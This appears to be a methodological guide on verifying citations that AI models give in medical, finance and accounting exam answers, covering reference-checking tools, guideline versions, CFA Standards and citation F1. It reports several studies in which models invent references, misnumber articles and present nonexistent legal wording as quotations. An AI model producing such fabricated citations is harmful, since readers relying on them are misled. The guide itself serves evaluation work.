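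The tool's score may depend on which string comes first. For example, comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, and reversing them gives 0.5. The effect should be small for whole titles, but a script ought to keep the order fixed. In strings of 200 characters or more, the tool also sets very common characters aside by default. This can change the score, so a tester with long titles should switch it off.

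### Comparing the other fields

A checker can use the authors, year and journal to tell a paper about men from the cited paper about women, and to judge whether a reference to a real paper is correct or misdescribed. That judgment depends on the rules for a match. Topaz and colleagues accepted an author list if the names given matched the start of the true list, in order, by surname and first initial. They accepted "et al.", but counted a correct first author followed by invented ones as an error. Years need some leeway, because a preprint and its published version can have different ones. A field missing from the index record neither confirms nor contradicts the citation.

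*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) shows how common errors in citation fields are. The researchers turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions that asked for the recommended treatment with references. Five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 all 70 questions in February and March 2026, with web search available, and checked the references against PubMed. The 350 responses contained 2,736 references, of which 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in all seven fields.

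| Field | References with an error |
|---|---|
| PubMed number | 37.28% |
| Title | 30.70% |
| Pages | 27.49% |
| Volume | 25.58% |
| Journal | 18.90% |
| Authors | 16.23% |
| Year | 7.24% |

Title errors affect the lookup most. ChatGPT-5 often shortened a title or blended it with that of a similar study. Even if all 195 fabricated references had a wrong title, at least 645 references to real papers, or a quarter of them, did too. A strict title threshold would have misclassified some of these as fabricated. Some of the 195 may be real, because the researchers' definition of "fabricated" included studies that PubMed doesn't list.

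Errors also came in groups. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too. Correct references also seem to cluster in certain responses. A typical response had eight references, and if each had an independent 49.34% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct about 0.4% of the time, but 28 responses (8%) had every reference correct. The researchers had the impression that well-established studies with distinctive titles were more often cited correctly.

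Author names were the least accurate field in the 26-model study but among the most accurate here. One reason may be that ChatGPT-5 could search the web. Another is that Topaz and colleagues checked the other fields only after the title had matched, so wrong titles could rarely be counted as field errors. A tester who checks only one or two fields could easily miss the ones with errors.

### Giving the verdict

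| What the lookup finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A record with the same title, and the other fields agree | The paper exists and the details are right |
| A record that is clearly the cited paper, but with a different identifier, author list, year or other detail | Misdescribed |
| No such paper in several working indexes, and a search by hand also fails | Fabricated |
| Several possible papers, a doubtful title match, or a kind of source that the indexes don't cover | Unverifiable, unless a person can settle it |

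One empty search isn't enough for the third row. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, found 239 references with no title match in the Semantic Scholar index. It treated them only as candidates, because index gaps, parsing errors or odd formatting could explain a missing match. It counted a reference as hallucinated only after repeated manual searches failed and reviewers found demonstrably false details.

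Language models tend to stop searching sooner. Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five database lookups per reference, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing. With lookups, it caught 96.7% of the faulty references, up from 83.7% without them, but it also flagged 47.8% of the correct ones, up from 41.1%.

### Four automated checkers

Four systems that carry out the whole lookup appeared in 2026: CiteAudit (Shi, Sun and colleagues), CiteCheck (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues), CiteTracer (Li, Lin and Ma, in *Source or It Didn't Happen*) and CiteAnchor (Tong and colleagues). All four retrieve records from outside sources and use a language model to compare them with the reference. This works better than asking a model directly. On the CiteCheck test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.7 without search and 81.2 with web search, while CiteCheck, which uses the same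 model to compare records, scored 88.7.

Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged references that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty references that the checker flags). Macro-F1 is the average F1 score over several verdicts.

| Checker | Verdicts | Test set | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | Real or fake | 6,086 references, of which 2,500 have generated faults | F1 0.959 |
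| | | 3,356 references from real manuscripts, of which 467 are fake | F1 0.838 |
| CiteCheck | Exact, minor fault, major fault | 982 physics references, about two thirds with generated faults; 792 used for the final test | Macro-F1 88.7, accuracy 88.9% |
| CiteTracer | Real, potential, hallucinated | 2,450 references, some with generated faults | Accuracy 97.55% |
| | | 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers | 97.1% caught |
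| CiteAnchor | Real or fake; if fake, whether the intended source can be found | The 3,356 references from CiteAudit | F1 0.841 |
| | | 423 of the fake ones | 74.7% resolved correctly |

The systems' designs differ mainly in how they use a record to decide whether a reference is real. CiteAudit labels a reference fake unless every field it checks is consistent with the evidence, with some tolerance for name formats and preprint dates. A real paper cited with a wrong author therefore gets the same label as an invented paper. To save time, CiteAudit immediately accepts a reference that is similar enough to one it has already verified, so in principle it could accept a slightly altered copy of an earlier reference.

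CiteCheck separates those two cases. It accepts a candidate paper only if its title is similar enough to the cited one. To score similarity, it divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other by the length of the longer title, then subtracts the result from one. The first two pairs of hip-fracture titles score 0.90 and 0.78 with this formula and 0.95 and 0.86 with 2M/T, so a threshold chosen for one formula doesn't carry over to the other. A language model then rates the match from 0 to 10. The researchers used 190 of the references to choose cut-offs of 7.25 for "exact" and 1.25 for "minor". CiteCheck had an F1 of 98.3 for invented papers but 81.7 for real papers with altered details, which are harder to catch because the system has to tell an error from an acceptable variation.

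CiteTracer compares the fields one at a time, using fixed rules for things like initials and journal abbreviations, and passes only the unresolved cases to language models. It gives the verdict "potential" when the evidence can't settle a case, such as "Kate" for "Katherine" or a page number that no index lists. It has a separate judge for each verdict. When Li and colleagues replaced the three judges with a single one, the F1 for "potential" fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

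CiteAnchor adjusts its search and rules to the type of source, and it checks whether a reference is wrong separately from identifying the intended paper. In one case, a reference to a real paper listed ten authors, seven of whom were not among the paper's 13 actual authors. The reference is wrong, but the title still identifies the paper. For 171 of the 423 fake references, nobody could identify one specific intended source, so the right response was to call them fake and offer no correction. CiteAnchor did so for 92.4% of them. The same model with ordinary web search did so for 31.0%, and for the rest it either accepted the reference or proposed a source for it.

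Only CiteAudit and CiteAnchor have results on the same test, and the choice between them depends on whether it is worse to miss a fake reference or to flag a real one. The original version of CiteAudit caught 444 of the 467 fake references and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 real ones. CiteAnchor caught 378 fake references and wrongly flagged 54 real ones. Tong and colleagues report a clearer lead for CiteAnchor when both systems use GPT-5.6 Luna, with an F1 score of 0.841 against 0.762 for CiteAudit. CiteAnchor cost about $12 for all 3,356 references, so checking a whole exam is affordable.

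High scores on generated faults deserve some suspicion. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in CiteAudit's generated test set, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in real manuscripts, where references are messier. CiteCheck's test consists entirely of physics references, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the faults. CiteTracer's 957 real-world references were all fabricated, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. In its generated test, CiteTracer called 34 of 1,023 correct references hallucinated and another 24 "potential". It was also 97.5% accurate on 1,000 biomedical references, which are closer to medical exams, but those faults were generated too.

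The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. Kim and colleagues found that a different checker came first when they changed how they scored citations that give wrong details for real works.

### Five tools in practice

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Badalova and Mayr of GESIS, a German social science institute, tried five other tools that anybody can use. Before running the tools, they checked 104 references from three documents by hand. They found 71 correct and 33 with problems, which ranged from wrong journals to papers that nobody could trace.

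| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

No tool was right about more than roughly half of the references it flagged. HalRef did no better than chance, since 31% of the references it flagged had a problem, compared with 32% of all the references. A fabrication rate taken directly from any of these tools would be far too high. The sample is small, and 65 of the references come from one document, so the tools could rank differently on other material, but there are too many false alarms for the choice of sample to explain.

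Badalova and Mayr trace the failures to a few causes:

- **Parsing.** The tools often extracted references from PDFs incorrectly, and then searched for a title that no paper has. Better parsing helps a great deal. In CiteTracer, adding a language model to a rule-based parser raised the share of correctly extracted author lists from 85.6% to 98.2%.
- **Missing metadata.** An index record may lack a field or disagree with another index, and a tool can mistake either for an error in the reference.
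- **Index coverage.** HalluCiteChecker searches only the ACL Anthology (papers on language technology), arXiv and DBLP (computer science). It would probably flag most real papers in a medical exam answer. Hallucinator also searches PubMed and Europe PMC, which makes it a more sensible choice there.

Database query limits and difficulty setting up the tools added to the problems. A tester checking an exam answer can avoid the parsing problem by pasting references into CheckIfExist one at a time.

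The tools were more reliable when they accepted a reference. RefChecker accepted 36, one of which had a problem, and CheckIfExist accepted 39, two of which did. A tester could therefore use either tool to set aside the references that are probably fine, and look up only the flagged ones by hand.

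## Checking citations of textbooks and clinical guidelines

Tools that look up papers do badly with textbooks and clinical guidelines, partly because of gaps in coverage. PubMed, for example, mainly indexes journal articles, so a search for a textbook may return only a review of the book, or nothing.

Title matching can also accept the wrong edition of a textbook or reject the right guideline. Suppose a model cites the 4th edition of *Orthopaedic Trauma*, the invented textbook from the broken-hip example, and the index lists only the 5th. The two entries differ by one character, so their 2M/T similarity score is 0.97 and a tool would accept the match. The current American guideline on cholesterol is the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026). (Dyslipidemia means abnormal levels of fats in the blood.) Its full title also has eleven abbreviations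 of medical organizations' names after the year. Most people leave these out, and the shortened title scores only 0.65 against the full one, so a tool may reject it.

The same guideline also appeared in two journals, *JACC* and *Circulation*, with different DOIs and page numbers. Its fifth "take-home message" is on page 9 of the advance copy in *JACC* and on page e1156 of *Circulation*. A tool that finds only one record may report a correct reference to the other as an error.

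Models often name only the book or the organization, which makes these citations harder to check. "The ACC/AHA guideline" could be any of the many guidelines that the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) have issued together, and a tool has no title to search for.

### A procedure for books and guidelines

| Step | Textbook | Guideline | If the step fails |
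|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the version | Library catalogues, the publisher's list of editions | The issuing body's site, a guideline directory | Fabricated if a thorough search shows that no such document exists |
| 2. Obtain the text | Library copy, interlibrary loan, the publisher's search or preview | The issuing body's site, the journal | Unverifiable |
| 3. Find the pinpoint | Page, then the index and the chapter | Recommendation or section number | Fabricated if the number doesn't exist, misdescribed if the passage is elsewhere |
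| 4. Compare the wording | Same claim, same patients, same figures | The same, plus the strength of the recommendation | Misrepresented |
| 5. Check the date | The edition in use when the exam was written | The version in force when the exam was written | Out of date, which the checker records separately |

A library catalogue usually gives a book's page count, and this can settle a pinpoint before anybody opens the book.

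A directory is a good place to start when checking a guideline citation. Guideline Central's *ACC/AHA Management of Dyslipidemia Guideline Summary* (2026) gives the publication date, both DOIs and a link to the free full text. But it names only four of the nine organizations that endorsed the guideline, and it was last updated three weeks before a correction to the guideline was published.

When a citation gives no edition or year, the checker should try the version in force at the time of the exam and note that the model didn't specify a version.

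A publisher's preview often shows only a line or two around a search term. That can confirm that a sentence is in the book, but the preview may leave out an exception in the next sentence. Many e-books have no fixed page numbers, so a mismatched page number in an e-book isn't evidence of an error until somebody has checked the printed edition.

Guideline committees choose their verbs to show how sure they are, so wording matters more in guidelines than in most sources. American cardiology guidelines use "should" for class 1 recommendations, "is reasonable" for class 2a and "may be reasonable" for class 2b. An answer that changes "is reasonable" to "must" misrepresents the guideline even if the drug and dose are right.

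The relevant date in the last step is when the examiners wrote the question, which may be a year or more before the exam. Exam boards sometimes publish a cut-off date for new guidelines, and the checker should use it if there is one. A citation of an old version is not hallucinated if that version exists and supports the answer.

### When the verdict is "unverifiable"

An empty search supports calling a citation fabricated only if the search would probably have found the source had it existed. Suppose half of the doubtful titles in a batch are real. If a catalogue lists 98% of real books of that kind, a title missing from it has about a 2% chance of being real. If it lists only 40%, the chance is about 38%. National library catalogues come close to 98% coverage for textbooks from large publishers, but no catalogue comes close to that for hospital handbooks, lecture notes or local protocols.

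"Fabricated" is therefore the right verdict in two situations:

- The checker has searched places that would almost certainly list the source, and it isn't there.
- The checker has the text or a reliable page count, and the cited page, chapter or recommendation doesn't exist.

A citation is unverifiable when there isn't enough evidence to confirm it or to show that it is hallucinated. This happens when the citation is vague, when the checker can't get the text, or when versions of the text disagree and nothing shows which one the model's answer or the exam was based on.

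A citation should be marked unverifiable only after a reasonable search, or the label may just reflect how soon the checker gave up. At a minimum, the checker should search two library catalogues and the site of the publisher or issuing body, look for an archived copy if the source is a web page, and ask a library or a colleague with a subscription for the text. If there are hundreds of citations, the checker can set a time limit for each, but it has to be the same for every model. Otherwise, models whose citations were checked for less time will tend to have more of them marked unverifiable.

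The report on the exam should count unverifiable citations separately and give the reason for each. "Too vague" is a fault in the answer, while "no access" may only reflect the checker's library. An entry could look like this:

> Harlow and Meade, *Orthopaedic Trauma*, 4th edition, p. 612, is unverifiable because we could not access the page. The catalogue lists this edition with 640 pages, but the publisher's preview leaves out p. 612, and two libraries had no copy. We last tried on 3 December 2026.

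If 8 of 100 citations are fabricated and 30 are unverifiable, the true fabrication rate could be anywhere from 8% to 38%. Counting the 30 as either fabricated or genuine would hide this uncertainty.

### Question banks and other closed sources

Many candidates practise on commercial question banks, such as UWorld's for medical, accounting and finance exams, and a model may cite a question from one as its source. Usually only subscribers can look up the question. The company can also rewrite it at any time, and there is no earlier edition to check. If nobody on the team has a subscription, the verdict is "unverifiable, no access", even if the question number looks suspicious.

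A subscriber who finds the question should record the date and the sentence that supports the answer, so that others can judge the evidence. If the bank's explanation cites a guideline or textbook, it makes sense to check that too, since more readers can open it. Checking it helps show whether the answer is right, but doesn't verify the citation of the question bank.

### One citation before and after March 2026

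The cholesterol guideline shows why the date matters. An exam question might describe a 66-year-old woman who has had a heart attack and a stroke. She takes the strongest statin treatment she can tolerate, and her LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, is 62 mg/dL. The question asks whether she needs a second drug.

Her history puts her at "very high risk" under both the 2018 guideline and its replacement. The 2018 column below follows the American College of Cardiology's official extract, *2018 Guideline on the Management of Blood Cholesterol* (2019).

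| | 2018 guideline | 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the title | Blood cholesterol | Dyslipidemia |
| First two authors | Grundy and Stone | Blumenthal and Morris |
| When to add a drug to the statin | LDL cholesterol is still 70 or above | LDL cholesterol is not yet below 55 |
| Which drug | Ezetimibe (a tablet) before a PCSK9 inhibitor (an injection) | Ezetimibe, a PCSK9 antibody or both |
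| Answer for this patient | No second drug | Add a second drug |

A model that answers "no second drug" and cites the 2018 guideline is right if the examiners wrote the question in 2024. On 13 March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) announced that the new guideline "retires and replaces" the old one. Since then, the same answer has been wrong for current practice. The citation is still accurate, because the 2018 guideline exists and supports the answer, so a checker who skips the last step would pass it.

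The change can also make an exam question's answer key outdated. Suppose the patient's LDL cholesterol is 85 and the question asks which drug to add, with ezetimibe and a PCSK9 antibody among the options. In 2018 the only right answer was ezetimibe. PCSK9 inhibitors were then expensive for their benefit, at more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2018). Prices have since fallen and longer safety data have become available, so Blumenthal and colleagues dropped the rule that ezetimibe comes first. Both options are now defensible, and a tester who reuses the old question has to correct the answer key before judging any model.

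An answer can also give the right number but cite the wrong source. The target of 55 predates 2026. *The role of structured inpatient lipid protocols*, a review of cholesterol treatment in hospital, reports that European cardiologists adopted it in 2019 and an ACC consensus document did so in 2022. An answer that gives "below 55" and cites the 2018 American guideline misrepresents that guideline, even though a cardiologist would probably accept the number.

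Old summaries can mislead the checker too. The ACC last updated its extract in June 2019, so it still has the threshold of 70 and no warning that a newer guideline exists. One of its pages now contains only a notice that the ACC removed the diagram to avoid confusion, so a citation of that diagram could look fabricated to anyone without an older copy.

### Wording that changes without a new edition

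In June 2026, Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) published a correction to the new guideline. The original described a blood test for apolipoprotein B, a protein on cholesterol-carrying particles, as particularly useful in people with triglycerides (a blood fat) above 200 mg/dL. The correction lowered the threshold to 150 or more. They changed the online version under the same DOI, so an answer that gives 200 matches the April issue of *Circulation* and any copy downloaded before the correction, but not the current text. Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2025) also published a correction to the American guideline on acute coronary syndromes, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The checker should record the date of the copy as well as the version.

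A guideline can also be inconsistent. In the advance *JACC* copy, the recommendation to add a second drug for patients at very high risk is class 1 in section 4.2.6 but class 2a in the summary table at the front. A model could cite either class and point to a real page. The same table lists genetic testing under section 4.3.3.2, probably a mistake for 4.2.4.2, since chapter 4 has no section 4.3. A model that copied the number would be citing a section that doesn't exist. That counts as fabrication under the strict definition, so the checker should note where the number came from. The June correction mentions neither problem.

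### Invented pages from real institutions

Citations of health organizations' web pages need the same checking. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six patient questions about general surgery to nine chatbots in August 2025, with and without the added request "Please provide references". They examined all 1,249 references. Some of the faulty ones cited nonexistent articles with plausible titles. Others gave invented web addresses that looked like pages of respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

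Five of the chatbots gave no hallucinated references. The rate was 1.9% for ChatGPT-5, 10% for DeepSeek R1, 25% for DeepSeek DeepThink and 34% for Grok 3. The last three rates are imprecise because these chatbots gave only 25 to 29 references each. The researchers counted irrelevant references as hallucinated, as well as nonexistent ones. All nine chatbots are now old, and Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, already had a rate of zero in the same test.

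A dead link to the Mayo Clinic doesn't prove that a model invented the page, because websites often move and delete pages. The checker should search the site for the title and then try a web archive, which keeps dated copies of pages. If the page is at another address, the citation is misdescribed. If the checker can't find the page anywhere, "fabricated" is a reasonable label for a large, frequently archived site, while "unverifiable" is safer for a small clinic's site.

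Paywalls were seldom an obstacle in this study. Even for the two DeepSeek systems, only 7% and 13% of the sources were behind one. Textbooks would probably be much harder to access. The bigger problem with the DeepSeek answers was that they listed references at the end without showing which statement each one supported. A checker can confirm that such a source exists but not what the model cited it for. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on this point, linking statements to the relevant part of the web page.

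### Guidelines that misrepresent their own sources

Clinical guidelines contain citation errors too. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, the small judge model they trained, to look for such errors in 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that cite a single source and had the model compare each one with the title and abstract of the cited paper.

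Med-V1 classified the cited paper as at least partly supporting the statement in 54% of cases and contradicting it in about 5%, or some 2,700 cases. In the rest, the abstract wasn't enough to tell. Two people reviewed 100 of the apparent contradictions and confirmed 32. The others included statements that were unclear out of context, abstracts with too little information, and mistakes by the model. Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 were about how well a treatment works. For example, one guideline cited a small trial as evidence that leg exercises before knee replacement improve physical function 12 weeks after the operation, but the trial found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

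If 32% of all the flags are correct, roughly 1.5% of the statements contradict their source. This figure leaves out statements that their source merely fails to support, so it can't be compared with the 17% rate of inaccurate quotations in medical publications generally. A confirmed error also doesn't mean that the guideline's advice is wrong, since other studies may support it.

These errors can reach exam answers in two ways. A model may repeat the claim about leg exercises and cite the guideline, which is a correct citation because the guideline does contain the claim. Or it may copy the guideline's reference and cite the trial, which misrepresents the trial. The checker has to compare the claim with the source cited in the answer, so only the second answer fails.

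## Checking citations of regulations, accounting standards and codes of conduct

Laws, accounting standards and professional codes are in some ways easier to check than textbooks. The issuing body often publishes the text for free, and article numbers, unlike page numbers, are the same in every copy. But a wrong article number is harder to notice because it often matches a real article. Many of these texts also have similar counterparts, such as the national equivalent of an international accounting standard or last year's version of a tax code.

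### Five checks for a numbered text

Legal citations are compact. "Article 97(1)(b) PSD2" means point (b) of paragraph 1 of Article 97 of PSD2, the European Union's second directive on payment services. A checker needs to confirm five things about a citation like this:

| Check | Question | Verdict if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Do these rules apply to this person or company, in this country? | Misrepresented, because the text can't establish what this person has to do |
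| Instrument | Is this the law, standard or code that contains the rule? | Misdescribed if the rule is in another instrument |
| Article | Does the number exist, and is the rule there? | Fabricated if there is no such number, misdescribed if the rule has a different one |
| Version in force | Is this the text that applied on the date that matters? | Out of date, which the checker records separately |
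| Wording | Is the text enough to establish the claim? | Misrepresented |

The first thing to check is the jurisdiction, because it determines which texts to consult. This check is easy to skip because an answer can accurately quote a rule from another jurisdiction.

When the cited article doesn't contain the rule, the checker should search the whole document for a distinctive phrase before giving a verdict. A reader could still act on the answer if the rule appears under another number, but it is much worse if the rule appears nowhere, because the model may have made up a legal duty.

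The best source for checking the version is a dated consolidated text, which incorporates all later amendments. Checking the wording usually takes longest, because drafters tend to put definitions and exceptions in separate articles. An article can seem to settle the question until the checker reads the definition of one of its terms.

### Checking a CFA Standard

Suppose a model answers a CFA ethics question like this:

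> C. The analyst breached Standard V(B)(4), which requires members to distinguish between fact and opinion.

CFA Institute's *Code of Ethics and Standards of Professional Conduct* consists of six unnumbered principles and 23 numbered Standards in seven groups. The Standards bind the institute's members and exam candidates in every country, so to check jurisdiction, the checker only has to confirm that the analyst is a member or candidate. If local law is stricter, Standard I(A) requires members to follow the law, and a full answer might have to cite that law too. The citation also names the right document, although a model could cite the institute's separate Asset Manager Code by mistake.

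The citation fails the article check, at least for the current text. Standard V(B) exists and covers communication with clients, but its fourth item is about identifying the factors that matter to an analysis. The duty to distinguish between fact and opinion is the fifth item.

The version check explains why. CFA Institute (2024) describes a new first item in V(B), on disclosing services and costs, which took effect on 1 January 2024. It moved every later item down by one, so V(B)(4) was the right pinpoint until then. Members had to comply from January 2024, but the exams tested the revised text only from 2025, according to *Changes to the Code of Ethics and Standards of Professional Conduct* (Stokes, 2023). V(B)(4) is therefore correct for a question from a 2024 exam but misdescribed for one from a 2026 exam. The wording passes in both cases because the model describes the duty correctly.

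The same revision added Standard I(E), on competence, and changed the title of VI(A) from "Disclosure of Conflicts" to "Avoid or Disclose Conflicts". But CFA Institute's *About the code* still lists the guidance on VI(A) under the old title. A model that uses the old title may have copied it from the institute's website, so the title alone is weak evidence that the model relied on the old version of the code.

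### When the Standard is real and the answer is wrong

The wording check can be less clear-cut. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one of GPT-5's wrong answers as an example. In the question, an analyst called Bali and his supervisor built a portfolio model for their own use. Their firm's research director reviewed it and said it didn't meet the firm's needs. They then sold it to a pension manager and told the firm. According to the answer key, neither broke the Standards. GPT-5 answered that both did, because they had no written consent from their employer, and cited Standards IV(A) and IV(B).

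Both Standards exist, and GPT-5 gave their titles correctly, but IV(B) supports its claims better than IV(A) does. Standard IV(A), on loyalty, is a single sentence that doesn't mention consent. The consent requirement is in the guidance, which CFA Institute's *Standard IV(A) Loyalty* (2024) prints below the rule. Under the guidance, members need their employer's consent before they offer a service that the employer also offers, or provide services through a paid business of their own. The guidance doesn't specify that this consent has to be in writing. CFA Institute's *Standard IV(B) Additional Compensation Arrangements* (2024) requires written consent for any payment that competes with the employer's interest or could reasonably be expected to conflict with it. GPT-5's paraphrase of IV(B) is close to the text.

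A checker would therefore pass the citation of IV(B), but would pass the citation of IV(A) only in part, and only if it includes the guidance. These results aren't enough to answer the exam question, which depends on whether selling a model that the firm had turned down conflicts with the firm's interests. That can't be determined from the text of the Standards. Patel and colleagues class the mistake as an error in applying a rule, which seems right for IV(B).

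The answer key needs checking too. As Patel and colleagues report it, the key's explanation is that IV(A) allows outside work if the employee tells the employer about its nature, duration and pay. But the current guidance on an independent business requires consent as well as notice, and the explanation doesn't discuss IV(B). The key may still be right, since a single sale is not obviously an independent business, but IV(A) supports it less firmly than the explanation suggests.

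### What the CFA exam studies measure

Patel and colleagues tested models on 980 mock questions from all three levels of the CFA exams. In two similar studies, Yao, Wang and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, 2025) used 1,560 multiple-choice questions from official mock exams, and Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, 2025) gave 23 models a mock Level III exam with multiple-choice and essay questions.

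| Study | Best scores | What the graders compared |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Level I: 97.6% (Gemini 3.0 Pro). Level II: 94.3% (GPT-5). Level III: 86.4% on multiple choice (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 92.0% on written answers (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | The letter chosen; for written answers, a model answer and a marking scheme |
| Yao and colleagues | OpenAI's o1 with passages from the curriculum: 94.8%, 91.4% and 87.7% at Levels I to III | The letter chosen |
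| Shetty and colleagues | Level III overall: 79.1% (o4-mini) and 75.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | The letter chosen; for essays, a model answer and a marking scheme |

(The abstract of the paper by Patel and colleagues gives the 97.6% as a Level II score by mistake.)

None of the three studies checked sources. In one of their two set-ups, Patel and colleagues told the models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, so there was nothing to check. In the other, they asked for reasoning but not for a source. Shetty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the essays. A certified human grader also marked the 989 essay answers that the models wrote with one of the prompting methods, and gave 5.6 points more on average, but still graded them against the reference answer.

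Yao and colleagues came closest to a citation test. For each question, their system fetched five passages from the official curriculum and gave them to the model, which had to choose a letter and explain its choice in up to 100 words. They didn't ask the model to identify the passage its explanation relied on. Adding one line to the prompt to request this would have produced 1,560 checkable citations per model. The researchers also sorted the wrong answers into errors of knowledge, reasoning, calculation and consistency, but that analysis would have missed a right answer that cited an invented Standard.

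Ethics questions, where models are most likely to cite numbered Standards, were also among the hardest. In the test by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5 got 4 of the 24 Level II ethics questions wrong, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 11 wrong. In the study by Yao and colleagues, access to the curriculum raised no model's Level II ethics score, and o1's score fell from 88.3% to 85.0%. The models may have already known the Standards but had trouble applying them, as in the Bali case, although the number of questions is small.

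All these models date from 2025 or earlier. A tester who wants to add a citation check could use a newer question set, such as *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), which has 318 questions in the style of Level III, including complex ethics cases.

### ChatGPT on the Portuguese accountants' ethics exam

One exam study, *Can ChatGPT be a knowledgeable and accurate ethical accountant?* (Albuquerque and Gomes dos Santos, 2026), did look at the articles that a model cited. It used the ethics exam that the Portuguese Order of Certified Accountants held in October 2024. The exam had four versions with 25 multiple-choice questions each, and the Order cancelled one question, which left 99.

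The researchers uploaded the Order's statutes and its ethics code, which has only 18 articles on fewer than nine pages, and told ChatGPT 4.0 to answer according to these texts and other Portuguese law. They then asked it the questions in Portuguese, one at a time. They didn't ask for article numbers, because they wanted to know what an ordinary user would get. They compared each answer with the official key and checked the legal basis ChatGPT gave for it.

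In the first round, 60 of the 99 answers were right. In 69 answers, ChatGPT named only a general source, typically the statutes and the ethics code. The researchers counted the source as correct in 66 of these, but this was an easy test because the prompt had named both texts. The other three failed the jurisdiction check because they relied on international accounting standards, which only a few Portuguese companies can use, when the national standards applied.

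The remaining 30 answers cited a specific provision, and 10 of these citations were wrong. ChatGPT named the wrong article of a suitable law in seven (misdescribed citations) and misread a suitable article in three (misrepresented citations). The study has no separate category for articles that don't exist, so it probably counted any such citation as a wrong article. The error rate is 33%, but with only 30 answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 51%.

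Six of the 10 wrong citations accompanied correct answers. Since 61% of all answers in the round were correct, there is no sign that citations were more trustworthy when the answer was correct. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

Uploading the statutes didn't prevent errors. In one answer, ChatGPT attributed a rule on disciplinary offences to Article 64 of the statutes, but the rule is in Article 78. It also cited Article 3 of the income tax code, which the researchers had not uploaded, for a definition that is in Article 2. More seriously, it cited Article 78.7 of the VAT code for a rule on how taxpayers prove that a debt has become doubtful, and presented the rule as wording from the code. The researchers found no such rule there. Checking that Article 78.7 exists would not catch this error, but searching the code for the supposed wording would.

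The study had four more rounds:

| Round | What the researchers asked | Questions | Right answers | Answers citing a specific provision | Wrong article | Misread article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exam question | 99 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | The same question again | 99 | 54 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The same question, if both earlier answers were wrong | 30 | 9 | 15 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Whether the official answer could be equally valid | 21 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
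| 5 | Whether the official answer, put as a statement, is correct | 21 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The error rate among specific citations was 67% in round three and 75% in round four, but this doesn't mean that repeating a question makes citations worse. Only the first two rounds covered the whole exam. From round three on, the researchers asked only the questions that ChatGPT had already failed at least twice, which were presumably the hardest, and in the last two rounds they also changed the wording.

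If each of ChatGPT's specific citations had a one-in-three chance of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors among the 12 in round two would be less than 1%. One possible explanation is that in round two ChatGPT mostly cited articles when the question mentioned one. Albuquerque and Gomes dos Santos noticed that specific citations usually came in reply to specific questions, and that answers became shorter and vaguer as a session went on. ChatGPT could also draw on earlier requests from the same account, so the second round was not an independent repeat. Over both rounds, 10 of 42 specific citations (24%) were wrong.

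ChatGPT got fewer questions right in round two, and 87 of its 99 answers gave the reader no article to look up. Counting only wrong citations would still make round two look like an improvement. It therefore makes sense to report both the error rate and the number of answers that cite a specific provision.

The rates come from an old model and shouldn't be applied to current ones. In a test on Thai law by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the best newer models invented almost no section numbers. But most of ChatGPT's errors here were about what real articles contain, and checking only that an article exists would miss such errors in newer models too.

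### Precision, recall and F1

Reading every cited article takes time. If an official answer lists the articles it relies on, a script can compare them with the model's list. It calculates two numbers:

precision = matching articles / articles the model cited

recall = matching articles / articles in the official answer

Precision falls when the model cites articles that aren't in the official answer, and recall falls when it leaves out articles that are. The F1 score combines them:

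F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Citation F1 measures how closely a model's citations match an official list, whereas the F1 scores for reference checkers measured how well a tool found faulty references.

In a made-up example, the official answer relies on Articles 4 and 97 of PSD2, and the model cites Articles 5, 64, 74, 97 and 98. Only Article 97 matches, so precision is 1/5, or 0.20, and recall is 1/2, or 0.50. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.20 × 0.50 / 0.70, or 0.29. F1 also equals twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the two lists, which here is 2/7. If the model had cited only Article 97, its F1 would have been 2/3, or 0.67.

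The score also depends on what counts as a match. All five citations are to the right directive, so F1 is 1 if the script compares only the names of laws. A study has to state the level at which it compares citations. The script must also treat "PSD2" and "Directive (EU) 2015/2366" as the same law, or it will count a correct citation as an error.

### Better marks for worse citations

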